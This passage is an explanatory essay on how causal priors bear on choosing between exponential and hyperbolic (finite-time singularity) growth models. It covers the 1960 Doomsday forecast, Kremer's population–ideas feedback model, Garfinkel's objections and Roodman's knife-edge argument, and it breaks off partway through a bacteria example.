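# Causal priors in choosing between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity

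## The two growth curves and what a causal prior is

Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate. A population that adds 2% a year, for example, doubles about every 35 years. In hyperbolic growth, the proportional rate rises with the size of whatever is growing, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a particular date, called a finite-time singularity. Over the last few thousand years, world population and gross world product (GWP, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year) have both grown faster as they got larger, roughly following a hyperbolic curve. Neither can become infinite, but how far to trust the curve, and up to what date, depends on both the data and what people know about why populations and economies grow.

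### The 1960 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960, from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and checked them so as to drop any that merely repeated another. They then fitted a curve by least squares, the method that picks the curve with the smallest total of squared misses. Their result was

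N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until infinity. The typical estimate missed the curve by about 7%. The fit put the date of infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, and the three engineers announced it as Friday 13 November 2026.

The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). Cohen also pointed out the error margin, which runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The day has now passed with about 8.2 billion people alive. The formula gives about 131 billion for 2025, according to NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026).

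The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs, though, that the forecast's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Stuart Umpleby, who has written a history of the episode, lists follow-up articles in *Science* titled *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987).

The growth rate had begun to fall long before then, as people chose smaller families. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts its peak at 2.1% a year in 1968 and notes that it has since fallen by half. (Estimates differ slightly. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* uses the United Nations' 2024 figures and puts the peak at over 2% in 1963; another Our World in Data page gives 2.3% for that year and 0.9% now.) By the 1960 formula, the growth rate should have risen from about 1.7% in 1968 to 2.9% in 1993, but it never returned to its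 1960s peak. Total population still stayed close to the curve, partly because it grew faster than the formula required in the late 1960s and was ahead of the curve when growth slowed. Anyone who checked the forecast against total population alone would have thought it sound for about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall.

### One equation for both curves

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are both solutions of a single equation. In the notation of Roodman's technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), it is

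dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the level (such as the number of people or dollars of output), s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides of the equation by y leaves the proportional growth rate on the left and s·y^B on the right. If B is zero, the growth rate is the constant s, so growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with the level, and each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. For example, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate if B = 1, and at about 1.4 times the rate if B = 0.5. Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote the exponent as 1/k, and their k of 0.990 makes B about 1.01.

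To solve the equation for a positive B, it helps to follow the quantity y^(−B) instead of y. As y rises, y^(−B) falls, and a line of calculus shows that it falls by the same amount, sB, in every unit of time. It therefore traces a straight line downwards from its starting value y0^(−B), and turning that line back into y gives the solution:

y(t) = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

A straight line that slopes downwards reaches zero sooner or later, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. The date is

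t_c = y0^(−B) / (s·B)

Any value of B above zero produces a singularity. This is easy to miss because the textbook hyperbola has B = 1 and the 1960 estimate was very close to that. A smaller exponent only postpones the date. Since s·y0^B is the starting growth rate, t_c is 1 divided by the product of B and that rate. If growth starts at 1% a year, the singularity is 100 years away with an exponent of 1, 1,000 years away with an exponent of 0.1, and 10,000 years away with an exponent of 0.01.

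The straight line also provides a practical test, which for B = 1 means plotting 1/N, where N is the population. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) does this with data up to 2023. From about 1800 the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, a few years from the date in the 1960 paper. After 2000 they bend above the line and are no longer on course to reach zero in 2030.

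Growth can also speed up forever without reaching infinity. Growth whose proportional rate keeps rising is called superexponential, and hyperbolic growth is only one kind. Roodman describes a model that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels, rather than on a power as in the equation above. Because logarithms rise very slowly, the result is doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially but the quantity is finite at every date.

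### A worked example

Suppose that something starts at a level of 1 and grows at first by 1% a year. The table follows it under three values of B, with a doubly exponential curve added for comparison. (Its growth rate is 1% times one plus the natural logarithm of the level, so that it too starts at 1%.)

| Growth model | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 90 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, B = 0 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | never |
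| Hyperbolic, B = 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 3.31 | year 200 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 | year 100 |
| Doubly exponential | 1.25 | 1.91 | 4.30 | never |

After 20 years, all four levels are within about 2.5% of one another. The historical estimates behind the 1960 curve differed from it by 7% on average, and errors of that size would hide these differences. Even at year 50, halfway to the singularity for B = 1, the exponential and the B = 0.5 curve are only about 8% apart.

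The table makes the curves look easier to tell apart than they are, because it holds the starting rate at 1% in every row, whereas someone fitting an exponential to real data can choose its rate. An exponential that starts at 1 and grows at 1.39% a year reaches 2 in year 50, as the B = 1 curve does, and stays within about 6% of that curve in between. If the data had errors of 7%, both would look like good fits over those 50 years. At year 100, however, the exponential reaches 4 while the B = 1 curve goes to infinity.

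The curve in the doubly exponential row has no singularity, yet it stays above the B = 0.5 curve until about year 187, thirteen years before the B = 0.5 curve becomes infinite. So acceleration, even when very fast, is a poor guide to whether a singularity lies ahead.

A series that covers many doublings distinguishes the two curves better. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman points out, while the earliest doublings surely took millennia, so no exponential with a single constant rate can fit both. The data still only weakly constrain how steeply the growth rate rises with the level, because a change in the exponent can be offset by a change in the singularity date. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, using population data up to 2000, tried three arbitrarily chosen singularity years, 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found best-fitting exponents equivalent to a B of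 about 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88. Yakovenko thinks these differences are too small, given the scatter in the data, to count against a simple B of 1, and argues that the years since 2000 favour 2030 once the formula allows for the recent slowdown. That seems fair, but choosing among the three dates required data from the slowdown.

Von Foerster and colleagues were more optimistic about early data. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins assume that the hyperbola is the right curve, which for Charlemagne was by far the larger uncertainty.

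### Bayes' rule and the causal prior

When the data do not separate two models, what someone believed about them beforehand carries the decision, and Bayes' rule gives the exchange rate between the two. Write H for the hyperbolic model, E for the exponential one and D for the data. In odds form the rule is

P(H|D) / P(E|D) = (P(D|H) / P(D|E)) × (P(H) / P(E))

The last ratio is the prior odds, the odds of H against E before anyone looks at the data. The middle ratio is the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed data if H is true divided by their probability if E is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds on the left.

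Prior odds matter most in the early decades, when a forecast would be most useful. In the worked example, someone starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the exponential over the B = 1 curve, both with a starting rate of 1%, and measures the level once, with an error of about 7%. A reading of 1.24 in year 20 gives a Bayes factor of 1.02 in favour of the hyperbola, so the odds stay at about 10 to 1 for the exponential. If the only reading is instead 1.9 in year 50, the Bayes factor is about 6 and the odds fall to 1.7 to 1. A reading of 9 in year 90 would overwhelm any prior a reasonable person could hold, but by then the singularity would be ten years away.

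A causal prior is the probability that someone gives to a growth model before fitting it, based on what they know about the processes that produce growth. Writers in this debate usually just say "priors", but "causal" distinguishes these from priors based on, for instance, a taste for simple equations or the record of how similar trends turned out. Roodman borrows a related distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, between an inside view, which reasons from the specifics of a case, and an outside view, which reasons from how often things of that kind have happened. His example of an inside view is that population growth is slowing and more countries are nearing the technological frontier, so the world economy should settle at 2.5% growth a year or less. This is causal reasoning against a singularity. Causal reasoning can also favour one, since Roodman holds that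 theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

The causal knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the series to which the model will be fitted, and this condition is easy to break. Someone may believe, based on the population record, that larger populations grow faster. If they then fit a hyperbola to that record and multiply their prior odds by the Bayes factor, they count the same evidence twice. Evidence on how people invent things, or on how family size responds to income, avoids this problem if it comes from separate observations.

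Causal knowledge about how individuals affect one another can decide the general shape of a growth equation before any fitting starts. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for a fixed supply of food, so a biologist expects their growth rate to fall as their numbers rise, and picks a curve that levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the human growth rate rises with population, arguing that people who communicate can join forces against nature.

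It can also bear on the parameters. An equation with B left open covers everything from near-exponential growth to an imminent singularity, and to find the probability that such a model gave to the data one has to average over the possible values of B, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(D|H) = ∫ P(D|B,H) · P(B|H) dB

(The constant s needs the same treatment.) Beliefs about B therefore affect the Bayes factor, not only the prior odds. Suppose the data clearly show that B is about 0.7. A model that spreads its prior probability evenly from 0 to 10 then gives the data about one-twentieth of the probability given by a model that spreads it evenly from 0.5 to 1. The narrower model's advantage is justified if there are good causal grounds for its range. Otherwise the range is a lucky guess or, worse, was chosen after seeing the data.

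Expectations about an exponent can be wrong. "Doomsday" (1960) tentatively introduced a growth rate that rose as a weak function of population, but its fit gave a strong dependence, with the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. For GWP since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is roughly half the 1960 figure but still implies a singularity.

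Finally, causal knowledge can set the range over which a model should hold, and it can sometimes settle the matter without any statistics. Pregnancy takes about nine months, so no human population can double faster than that. Even if every woman bore a child at once, the population would grow by only about half. In the 1960 formula, the doubling time is about half the time left before the predicted population becomes infinite. It drops below nine months in the middle of 2025, so the formula had to fail by then, regardless of the data up to 1958.

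The same goes for the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues extended their curve backwards, partly for fun, and got 200,000 people a million years ago and a first solitary human about 200 billion years ago. That is several times any estimate of the age of the universe (they quoted 24 billion years). They noted that the assumption of communicating individuals loses some of its meaning that far back.

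Limiting the range over which a model holds doesn't change how well it fits the data within that range, but it does lower the probability of the forecast. That probability is the chance that the model is right for the period of the data, multiplied by the chance that, if so, it still holds at the later date. A person in 1960 might have been 90% sure that the hyperbola described the previous two thousand years and, if it did, given it a 20% chance of lasting another fifty years. The probability of the population it implied for 2010 would then be 18%. The 24 estimates could support the 90%, but the 20% had to come from a view about whether couples would keep having as many children as before.

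## The feedback between population and ideas

The usual causal argument for hyperbolic growth is that population and ideas form a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and the extra people have more ideas. Von Foerster and his colleagues simply posited their growth equation, but Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived one from assumptions about production, births and invention. Later arguments about the loop mostly start from his model.

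### Kremer's model step by step

Kremer begins with a production function, a formula for how much a society can make from what it has:

Y = A · L^α · T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of people and T is the amount of land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If people and land both double, output doubles. If only the number of people doubles, output rises by less, because each person has less land to work. The amount of land never changes, so Kremer chooses units that make T equal to 1. Income per person is then

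Y/L = A / L^(1−α)

The exponent 1−α is land's share of output, roughly the fraction landlords would collect. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half, and even very poor economies include some work other than farming. With a share of one-third, doubling the population without new technology cuts income per person by about a fifth.

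The assumption about births comes from Thomas Malthus. Population rises when income per person is above some level m and falls when it is below. Kremer supposes that the adjustment is immediate, so that income always equals m. Solving for the number of people gives

L = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Technology therefore determines the size of the population. With a land share of one-third, the outer exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people without raising income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the Malthusian hypothesis similarly: better technology brought only temporary gains in income and eventually a larger population that was not significantly richer. The broad facts seem consistent with this. Jones (1999) reports in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that average living standards appear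 to have risen very little for thousands of years, although technology improved and population grew a great deal.

That leaves invention. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = g · L

This step relies on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not reduce anyone else's. A loaf is gone once a family eats it, but a farmer can rotate crops without stopping the neighbours from doing the same. Inventing a plough takes the same work whether ten people or ten million will use it. Growth therefore depends on total inventions rather than inventions per head. If ideas were used up like loaves, a population twice the size would produce twice as many but have to divide them among twice as many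 people, so the growth rate would stay the same.

Everything is now in place. Taking logarithms of the population equation and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at g·L, so

(dL/dt)/L = (g/(1−α)) · L

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so growth is hyperbolic, with a scale exponent B of 1. Kremer notes that population would become infinite at a finite date without the demographic transition, in which birth rates fall as income rises.

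The L in these equations covers everyone whose inventions can eventually spread to everyone else, and Kremer sets no limit on how long the spread can take. The model therefore doesn't imply that populous countries are inventive or rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technology from all over the world and has the skills and institutions to do so.

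Kremer also considers whether poverty could break the loop, since crowding lowers income and poor people may invent less. If a war or a change of taste altered the population but not technology, a larger population would produce fewer inventions in total only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. In the model, this problem disappears in the long run because population grows in response to better technology and income stays at m.

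### One loop, several curves

The model's causal claims are that people produce ideas and that ideas support a larger population. That technology grows in exact proportion to population is an additional assumption, and Kremer says he makes such restrictive assumptions to keep the model tractable. Other assumptions preserve the feedback between population and ideas but change the shape of the growth curve.

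Ronald Lee's 1988 doubly exponential model, on which Kremer built, also combines a fixed stock of natural resources with population and technology that each affect the other's growth. Lee's reasons were slightly different because he followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow the old ones. Kremer objects that, if so, rising incomes should have reduced the effort to invent, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

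For the shape of the curve, though, what matters is Lee's use of logarithms. In a stripped-down version, technology grows at a rate of c + h·ln L, where c and h are constants. If population again adjusts at once, its growth rate is

d(ln L)/dt = (c + h·ln L) / (1−α)

In this version of Lee's model, the growth rate of population rises linearly with the logarithm of population. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and population never becomes infinite. Each tenfold rise in population adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas in Kremer's model it multiplies the growth rate by ten.

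The verbal story gives no reason to prefer one of these over the other, but a long enough population record can. In the population table that Kremer compiled, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and was growing by 0.0045% a year. In 1960 it had 3 billion and was growing by 2%. A growth rate that rises linearly with ln L and passes through both points would have been about 1.1% a year in 1 CE, with population doubling every 60 years or so, but the table gives 0.06%. The ancient figures are rough, but an error of that size is hard to believe, so the stripped-down logarithmic model does badly over twelve thousand years. That judgement rests on the population record, so it is not part of a causal prior.

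Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed the equation for ideas instead. If technology grows in proportion to the number of people doing research, growth should have sped up in industrial countries as research expanded, and Jones argued that it had not. His alternative is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of people looking for ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they stimulate one another. The exponent β describes how much harder each proportional improvement becomes as technology advances. Kremer's simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

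(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ / A^β

With β above zero and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology improves. It can hold steady only if L^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. If population grows at a fixed rate n, L^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology, so the steady rate is

growth rate of technology = λn/β

For example, if population grows by 1% a year, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, technology growth settles at 2% a year. This steady-state rate changes only if n, λ or β changes. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research within the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) describes that rate as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. A larger population raises the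 level of income in this model but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

The exponential result depends on that outside source of people. Suppose instead that Jones's equation governs ideas while Malthus governs births. Technology is then proportional to L^(1−α), and putting this into the growth rate gives a population that grows hyperbolically or not according to the sign of

B = λ − β · (1−α)

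With the same λ of 1 and β of 0.5, and a land share of one-third, B is 0.83. The same equation for invention thus produces steady exponential growth when births don't depend on the food supply, and a finite-time singularity when they do. Kremer gives a more extreme case, in which every invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, so β is 1, and B is still positive, at two-thirds.

Many pairs of λ and β in the formula give the same B, so the population curve alone is weak evidence about what caused it. Kremer points out that λ = 0 and β = −3 would also fit the record, again with a land share of one-third. Population would then have no effect on invention, and technology would accelerate because existing technology speeds up further invention. Kremer rejects this version because technology has roughly doubled since the Second World War. With β = −3, that doubling would have made its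 growth rate eight times as high, and no such increase occurred. Since β can't be much below zero, λ has to be about 1 or more to produce the B of about 1 that he found in the population record.

Following a suggestion from the economist Robert Lucas, Kremer calculates λ and β by assuming that technology now grows by 2% a year and population in the most inventive economies by 1%, and that B was 1 in the past. He gets λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. These values are useful for a unified account of past and present, but using them to justify a prior centred on B = 1 would be circular, because he assumed that value for the past to derive them.

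### Regions cut off by rising seas

Better evidence for the loop would come from regions that developed separately. Kremer found such evidence in the regions that rising seas isolated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE. Melting ice flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World (Eurasia and Africa), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

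By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had agriculture, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, while the Australians were hunter-gatherers. Kremer, relying on an article by Jared Diamond, reports that the Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers only about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

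Kremer went beyond the ranking and used his model to predict each region's population density in 1500. He assumed that every region had 0.031 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BCE and that all land was equally good. He then chose the strength of the population effect so that the prediction for the Old World matched its actual density. The last column of the table repeats his calculation with B = 0.5.

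| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (million) | People per km² | Predicted, B = 1 | Predicted, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.22 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

Kremer's version gets the population densities of Australia and Tasmania about right, including their similarity even though Australia is more than 100 times as large. Its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure, and the true gap may be wider because that figure uses a low estimate of the American population, 14 million. To match the Old World, the version also needs population to affect growth about six times as strongly as Kremer estimates from the world population series.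 He can reduce the error for the Americas by starting with 10 million people worldwide in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, which raises the predicted density to about 0.2.

Lowering B to 0.5 does nearly the same for the Americas but makes the prediction for Australia more than twice the actual density. Four regions are too few to determine the exponent, especially when land quality differs so much between them. We would expect the same ranking with any positive B.

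Kremer calculates that if technology were independent of population, the chance of the four regions falling in order of size would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island. Four regions can be ordered in 24 ways, so their ranking can support the loop by a Bayes factor of at most 24 against a rival model that treats every order as equally likely. The factor reaches 24 only if Kremer's model was certain to get the order right.

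That alternative is easy to reject. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates. If those drove technology and the number of inventors made no difference, the larger regions would still have come out ahead, and the Bayes factor against this explanation would be close to 1. The sample is also so small that one region out of order would have spoiled the result, and historians knew the order long before anyone built a model to explain it.

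The loss of bone tools in Tasmania is harder to explain by a shortage of species, and fits the idea that a small population struggles to keep its skills. Kremer's basic equation can't produce such a loss, because it only allows technology to improve. He mentions that one could add a rate of knowledge decay, which would allow small societies to stagnate or die out.

Ancient Britain is a weaker example because, as Kremer accepts, it was never as isolated as the other regions. It fell behind the continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming, around 4000 BCE, and metalworking, around 2300 BCE. This supports the view that contact with a larger pool of inventors is important. The comparison as a whole gives moderate support to the claim that more people meant faster technological progress before modern times, but it is much weaker evidence about the form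 of the relationship.

### Garfinkel's objections

The most detailed criticism of the mechanism appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) argues that Kremer's model probably overstates innovation's contribution to growth before the industrial era. Its main example is China between about 200 and 1800 CE. Working from his memory of a history of the Chinese economy, Garfinkel attributes much of the growth to new crops (early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later plants from the Americas), drained marshes, terraced hillsides, and wider markets. Better machines and farming methods seem to have mattered less. Garfinkel describes his reading on the history of agriculture as shallow, so the example only gives a reason to doubt the model.

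Some of these examples fit Kremer's model better than others. A new crop is much like an idea because farmers can multiply the seed, and Kremer allows inventions to spread slowly between regions. But American crops reached China after ships crossed the oceans, and world population does little to explain when that happened. Draining marshes is a more serious problem for the model because it increases T, the quantity of land, which Kremer holds fixed. A society can also drain marshes for centuries with methods it already has. This kind of growth should slow as suitable land runs out, whereas the feedback loop makes growth speed up.

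In the comments on the post, Roodman replied to the related complaint that the model leaves out institutions and culture. He wrote that economists normally count both as technology, because A stands for anything that affects how much a society gets from its inputs. He added that more people may also mean more societies that happen upon different arrangements and serve as examples to others. Garfinkel doubted that institutions and cultures develop by accumulating ideas in this way.

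Roodman is right about the definition of A, but the more A includes, the weaker the causal grounds for Kremer's equation. The case for making technology grow in proportion to population was that each extra person is another potential inventor and that everybody can copy a good invention. Nobody has shown that legal systems or attitudes to commerce improve at a rate that depends on the size of the population.

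Garfinkel also offers a thought experiment, which he admits stretches the theory unfairly. In it, the world of 10,000 BCE keeps its technology but has as many people as the world of 2020. If the easiest discoveries come first (β above zero), the equation for ideas implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than people do today, because they would have as many potential inventors and far more easy discoveries left to make. Most readers will find this hard to believe, partly because foragers who keep moving can't build up much equipment. The model leaves out such differences between ways of life.

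Garfinkel's other objection is that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, though he reports that the answer depends on the method of estimation. Lowering B to somewhat below 1 wouldn't remove the singularity, since any positive B still gives one, as Roodman pointed out and Garfinkel accepted.

In the formula B = λ − β·(1−α), a large enough β, the rate at which improvements get harder, would bring B down to zero. Recent work on falling research productivity suggests that β is large, and Roodman cites a 2020 estimate of 3.1 by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With λ = 1 and a land share of one-third, B is then 1 − 3.1/3, or about −0.03, and growth is no longer hyperbolic. With a land share of 0.1, which Kremer also considers in a version of the model that includes capital, the same β leaves B at 0.69.

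Roodman's paper concludes that these estimates are compatible with explosive growth. He treats total output, rather than the number of researchers, as the input to invention, which raises β to 4.0 for the United States between 1930 and 2015. In his illustrative model, an economy with constant output is unstable if β is below 10. That limit reflects a natural-resource share of 0.1, and Kremer's formula gives the same limit for a land share of 0.1 when λ is 1. For a land share of one-third, the limit is 3, which both estimates of β exceed.

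Whether the loop produces a singularity therefore depends heavily on land's share of output in mostly farming societies, where 0.1 looks low. It depends just as much on whether a β from twentieth-century American research applies to farmers who improved their ploughs and seed by trial and error. Their β may have been much smaller, but there is little direct evidence. A causal prior for B based on these two quantities would have to be wide, with much of its probability between zero and 1 and some at or below zero.

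## Whether exponential growth is a special case

Growth is exponential only if B is exactly zero. A wide, smooth prior for B gives this case no probability, because it spreads probability over a continuous range in which no single value has any. Economists call a result that depends on an exact parameter value a knife-edge result. The knife-edge argument is that exponential growth therefore needs a special explanation, while superexponential growth does not, because it occurs over a range of values, which does have some probability.

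A B of exactly 0.55 also has zero probability, but this matters little because 0.54 and 0.56 give similar curves with slightly different singularity dates. At zero, the long-run behaviour changes. Any B above zero leads to a singularity, while with any B below zero growth continues forever but keeps slowing. If B is −0.5, for example, growth that starts at 2% a year falls to 1% after a century. The level has quadrupled by then, whereas steady 2% growth would have multiplied it by 7.4. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, argue that growth theory needs a broader idea of regular growth than the exponential. They illustrate this with Jones's 1995 equation for ideas, which produces slowing growth of this kind when the population is constant. So ruling out a B of exactly zero does not by itself favour a singularity.

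The knife-edge argument is about where a curve ends up, so it also doesn't rule out growth that looks exponential for centuries. Suppose B is 0.01 and growth starts at 2% a year. After 200 years the level is about 59 times as high, but the growth rate has risen only to 2.08%, a change too small to detect in any historical series. How nearly exponential we should expect growth to be over such a period depends on how much prior probability lies near B = 0, and a smooth prior can put plenty there.

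### When every input responds to output

Roodman strengthens the argument by starting from parameters with an economic meaning. In his model, society invests part of its output in every input to production, so all the inputs are endogenous, meaning that the growth of each depends on the others. Constant positive growth then requires an exact coincidence among the parameters.

Two inputs are enough to show why. Let A be technology, and let K be everything else that people can produce more of, including machines, skills and (because food supports births) people themselves. Output is

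Y = A · K^α

The exponent α is below 1 because land and other natural resources are fixed. Society puts constant shares of output, s_K and s_A, into the two inputs:

dK/dt = s_K · Y

dA/dt = s_A · A^φ · Y

The technology feedback parameter φ is positive if existing technology makes investment in new technology more productive, and negative if it makes it less productive. Dividing each equation by the level of its input gives the growth rates:

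g_K = s_K · A · K^(α−1)

g_A = s_A · A^φ · K^α

Taking logarithms and differentiating then shows how quickly the growth rates themselves change, in proportional terms:

change in g_K = g_A − (1−α) · g_K

change in g_A = φ · g_A + α · g_K

For growth to be constant, both changes must be zero. The first requires g_A to equal (1−α)·g_K. Putting that into the second leaves

(φ·(1−α) + α) · g_K = 0

Either nothing grows, or the bracket is exactly zero, which requires φ = −α/(1−α). In Roodman's example, fixed natural resources have a share of 0.1, so α is 0.9 and φ would have to be exactly −9. His general version, for any number of inputs, collects the coefficients on the growth rates into a matrix (here with rows φ, α and 1, α−1). Constant growth requires this matrix to have a determinant of zero. Such a matrix is called singular, but the term is unrelated to a singularity in time.

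The same two equations show what happens at other values of φ. The ratio of g_A to g_K always moves towards 1/(1−φ), provided φ is below 1. Call that ratio r. Once the system has settled there, growth speeds up if r is greater than 1−α, because better technology then raises returns faster than the shortage of natural resources lowers them. Output follows the single equation for growth used earlier, with

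B = (r + α − 1) / (r + α)

The table shows the results for α = 0.9.

| φ | Growth of technology relative to K (r) | B for output | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.47 | hyperbolic |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.36 | hyperbolic |
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | hyperbolic |
| −9 | 0.10 | 0 | exponential |
| −12 | 0.08 | −0.02 | slows down |

Steady growth is easy to produce if one input grows for reasons outside the model. Suppose technology improves by 0.2% a year whatever happens to output. K's growth rate then falls if it is above 2% a year and rises if it is below, so it settles at 2%. Growth would settle at a steady rate in a similar way for any α below 1. The neoclassical growth model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s reaches steady growth in this way. Roodman objects that such a model assumes a constant rate and then returns it as a result. He argues that over thousands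 of years, population, capital and technology must all have depended on output.

Instability can also lead to decline. Roodman simulated a version with four changing inputs (technology, capital, population and skills) that wear out or die off. He ran it twice, starting all inputs except population about 0.3% higher in one run. The higher start, which he chose to produce an explosion, led to one around 1800, while the lower start led to a poverty trap. A model in which everything depends on everything else therefore supports the view that steady growth is unusual more strongly than the view that growth accelerates.

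Critics of explosive forecasts also appeal to the knife edge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* discusses a simple model in which output depends on accumulated inputs raised to a power. Growth eventually runs out if the power is slightly below 1 and becomes hyperbolic if it is above 1. The article dismisses forecasts of explosive growth from AI as a trivial consequence of this sensitivity. A small change in the power can reverse the forecast, but hyperbolic growth doesn't require an exact value, since any power above 1 produces it. The forecast therefore depends on whether machines that replace workers would push the power above 1.

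### Falling research productivity

Evidence that research has become less productive seems at first to count against acceleration. Roodman adapted the US estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of an index of skilled wages. This gave the β of 4.0 reported earlier, which corresponds to φ = 1 − β = −3.

With a φ of −3, each time technology doubles, a fixed research budget produces only one-sixteenth of the growth rate it did before. To keep technology growing by 1% a year, research spending has to grow by 4% a year.

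In the two-input model, though, the budget isn't fixed. As the table shows, technology's growth rate settles at a quarter of K's, while the drag from fixed resources is only a tenth of K's growth rate. Output therefore grows fast enough to fund the harder research and still accelerate. Roodman's comparison is for an economy with constant output. His limit for instability, expressed in terms of φ, is −9, so at −3 a small upward push still sets off self-reinforcing growth.

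The comparison shows that growth can accelerate even as research productivity falls, so the fact that research is getting harder isn't enough to imply exponential growth. But the comparison doesn't establish that the actual economy is on the explosive side, because the limit of −9 depends on the small share of natural resources, as the last section explained.

The limit also depends on the assumption that more output produces more people. In Roodman's example, the inputs that respond to output have a combined share, α, of 0.9, made up of 0.3 each for capital, population and skills. If births stop responding to output, α falls to 0.6, and the same formula puts the limit at −1.5. The estimate of −3 is then below the limit, so growth can no longer explode. If population grows by 1% a year regardless of output, output growth settles at 2% a year. This doesn't require a coincidence, because any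 φ below −1.5 would give a steady rate. The outcome of Jones's equation, discussed earlier, also depends on whether births respond to output.

Even where the model produces a singularity, a φ of −3 makes the exponent B only 0.13, compared with the 0.55 Roodman estimated from GWP since 10,000 BCE. An economy already on its hyperbolic path and growing by 3% a year would reach the singularity in about 256 years if B were 0.13 and in about 61 years if it were 0.55.

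Roodman also does the calculation in reverse, converting his 0.55 into a φ of about 0.20 (standard error 0.18), which would mean that the returns to research spending were roughly constant over the very long run. He suggests that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years without a clear trend over the longer period. That is possible, but he derives the 0.20 from the GWP series, so it can't be part of a causal prior for fitting that series.

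### Structural reasons for an exponent of zero

The knife-edge argument assumes that B could have been anything. For some processes, knowledge of the cause rules out every value but one. Imagine two colonies of bacteria in separate dishes, both with plenty of food. Write f(N) for the number of bacteria that a colony of size N adds in an hour. If the bacteria don't affect one another, moving them all into one large dish changes nothing, so

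f(N1 + N2) = f(N1) + f(N2)

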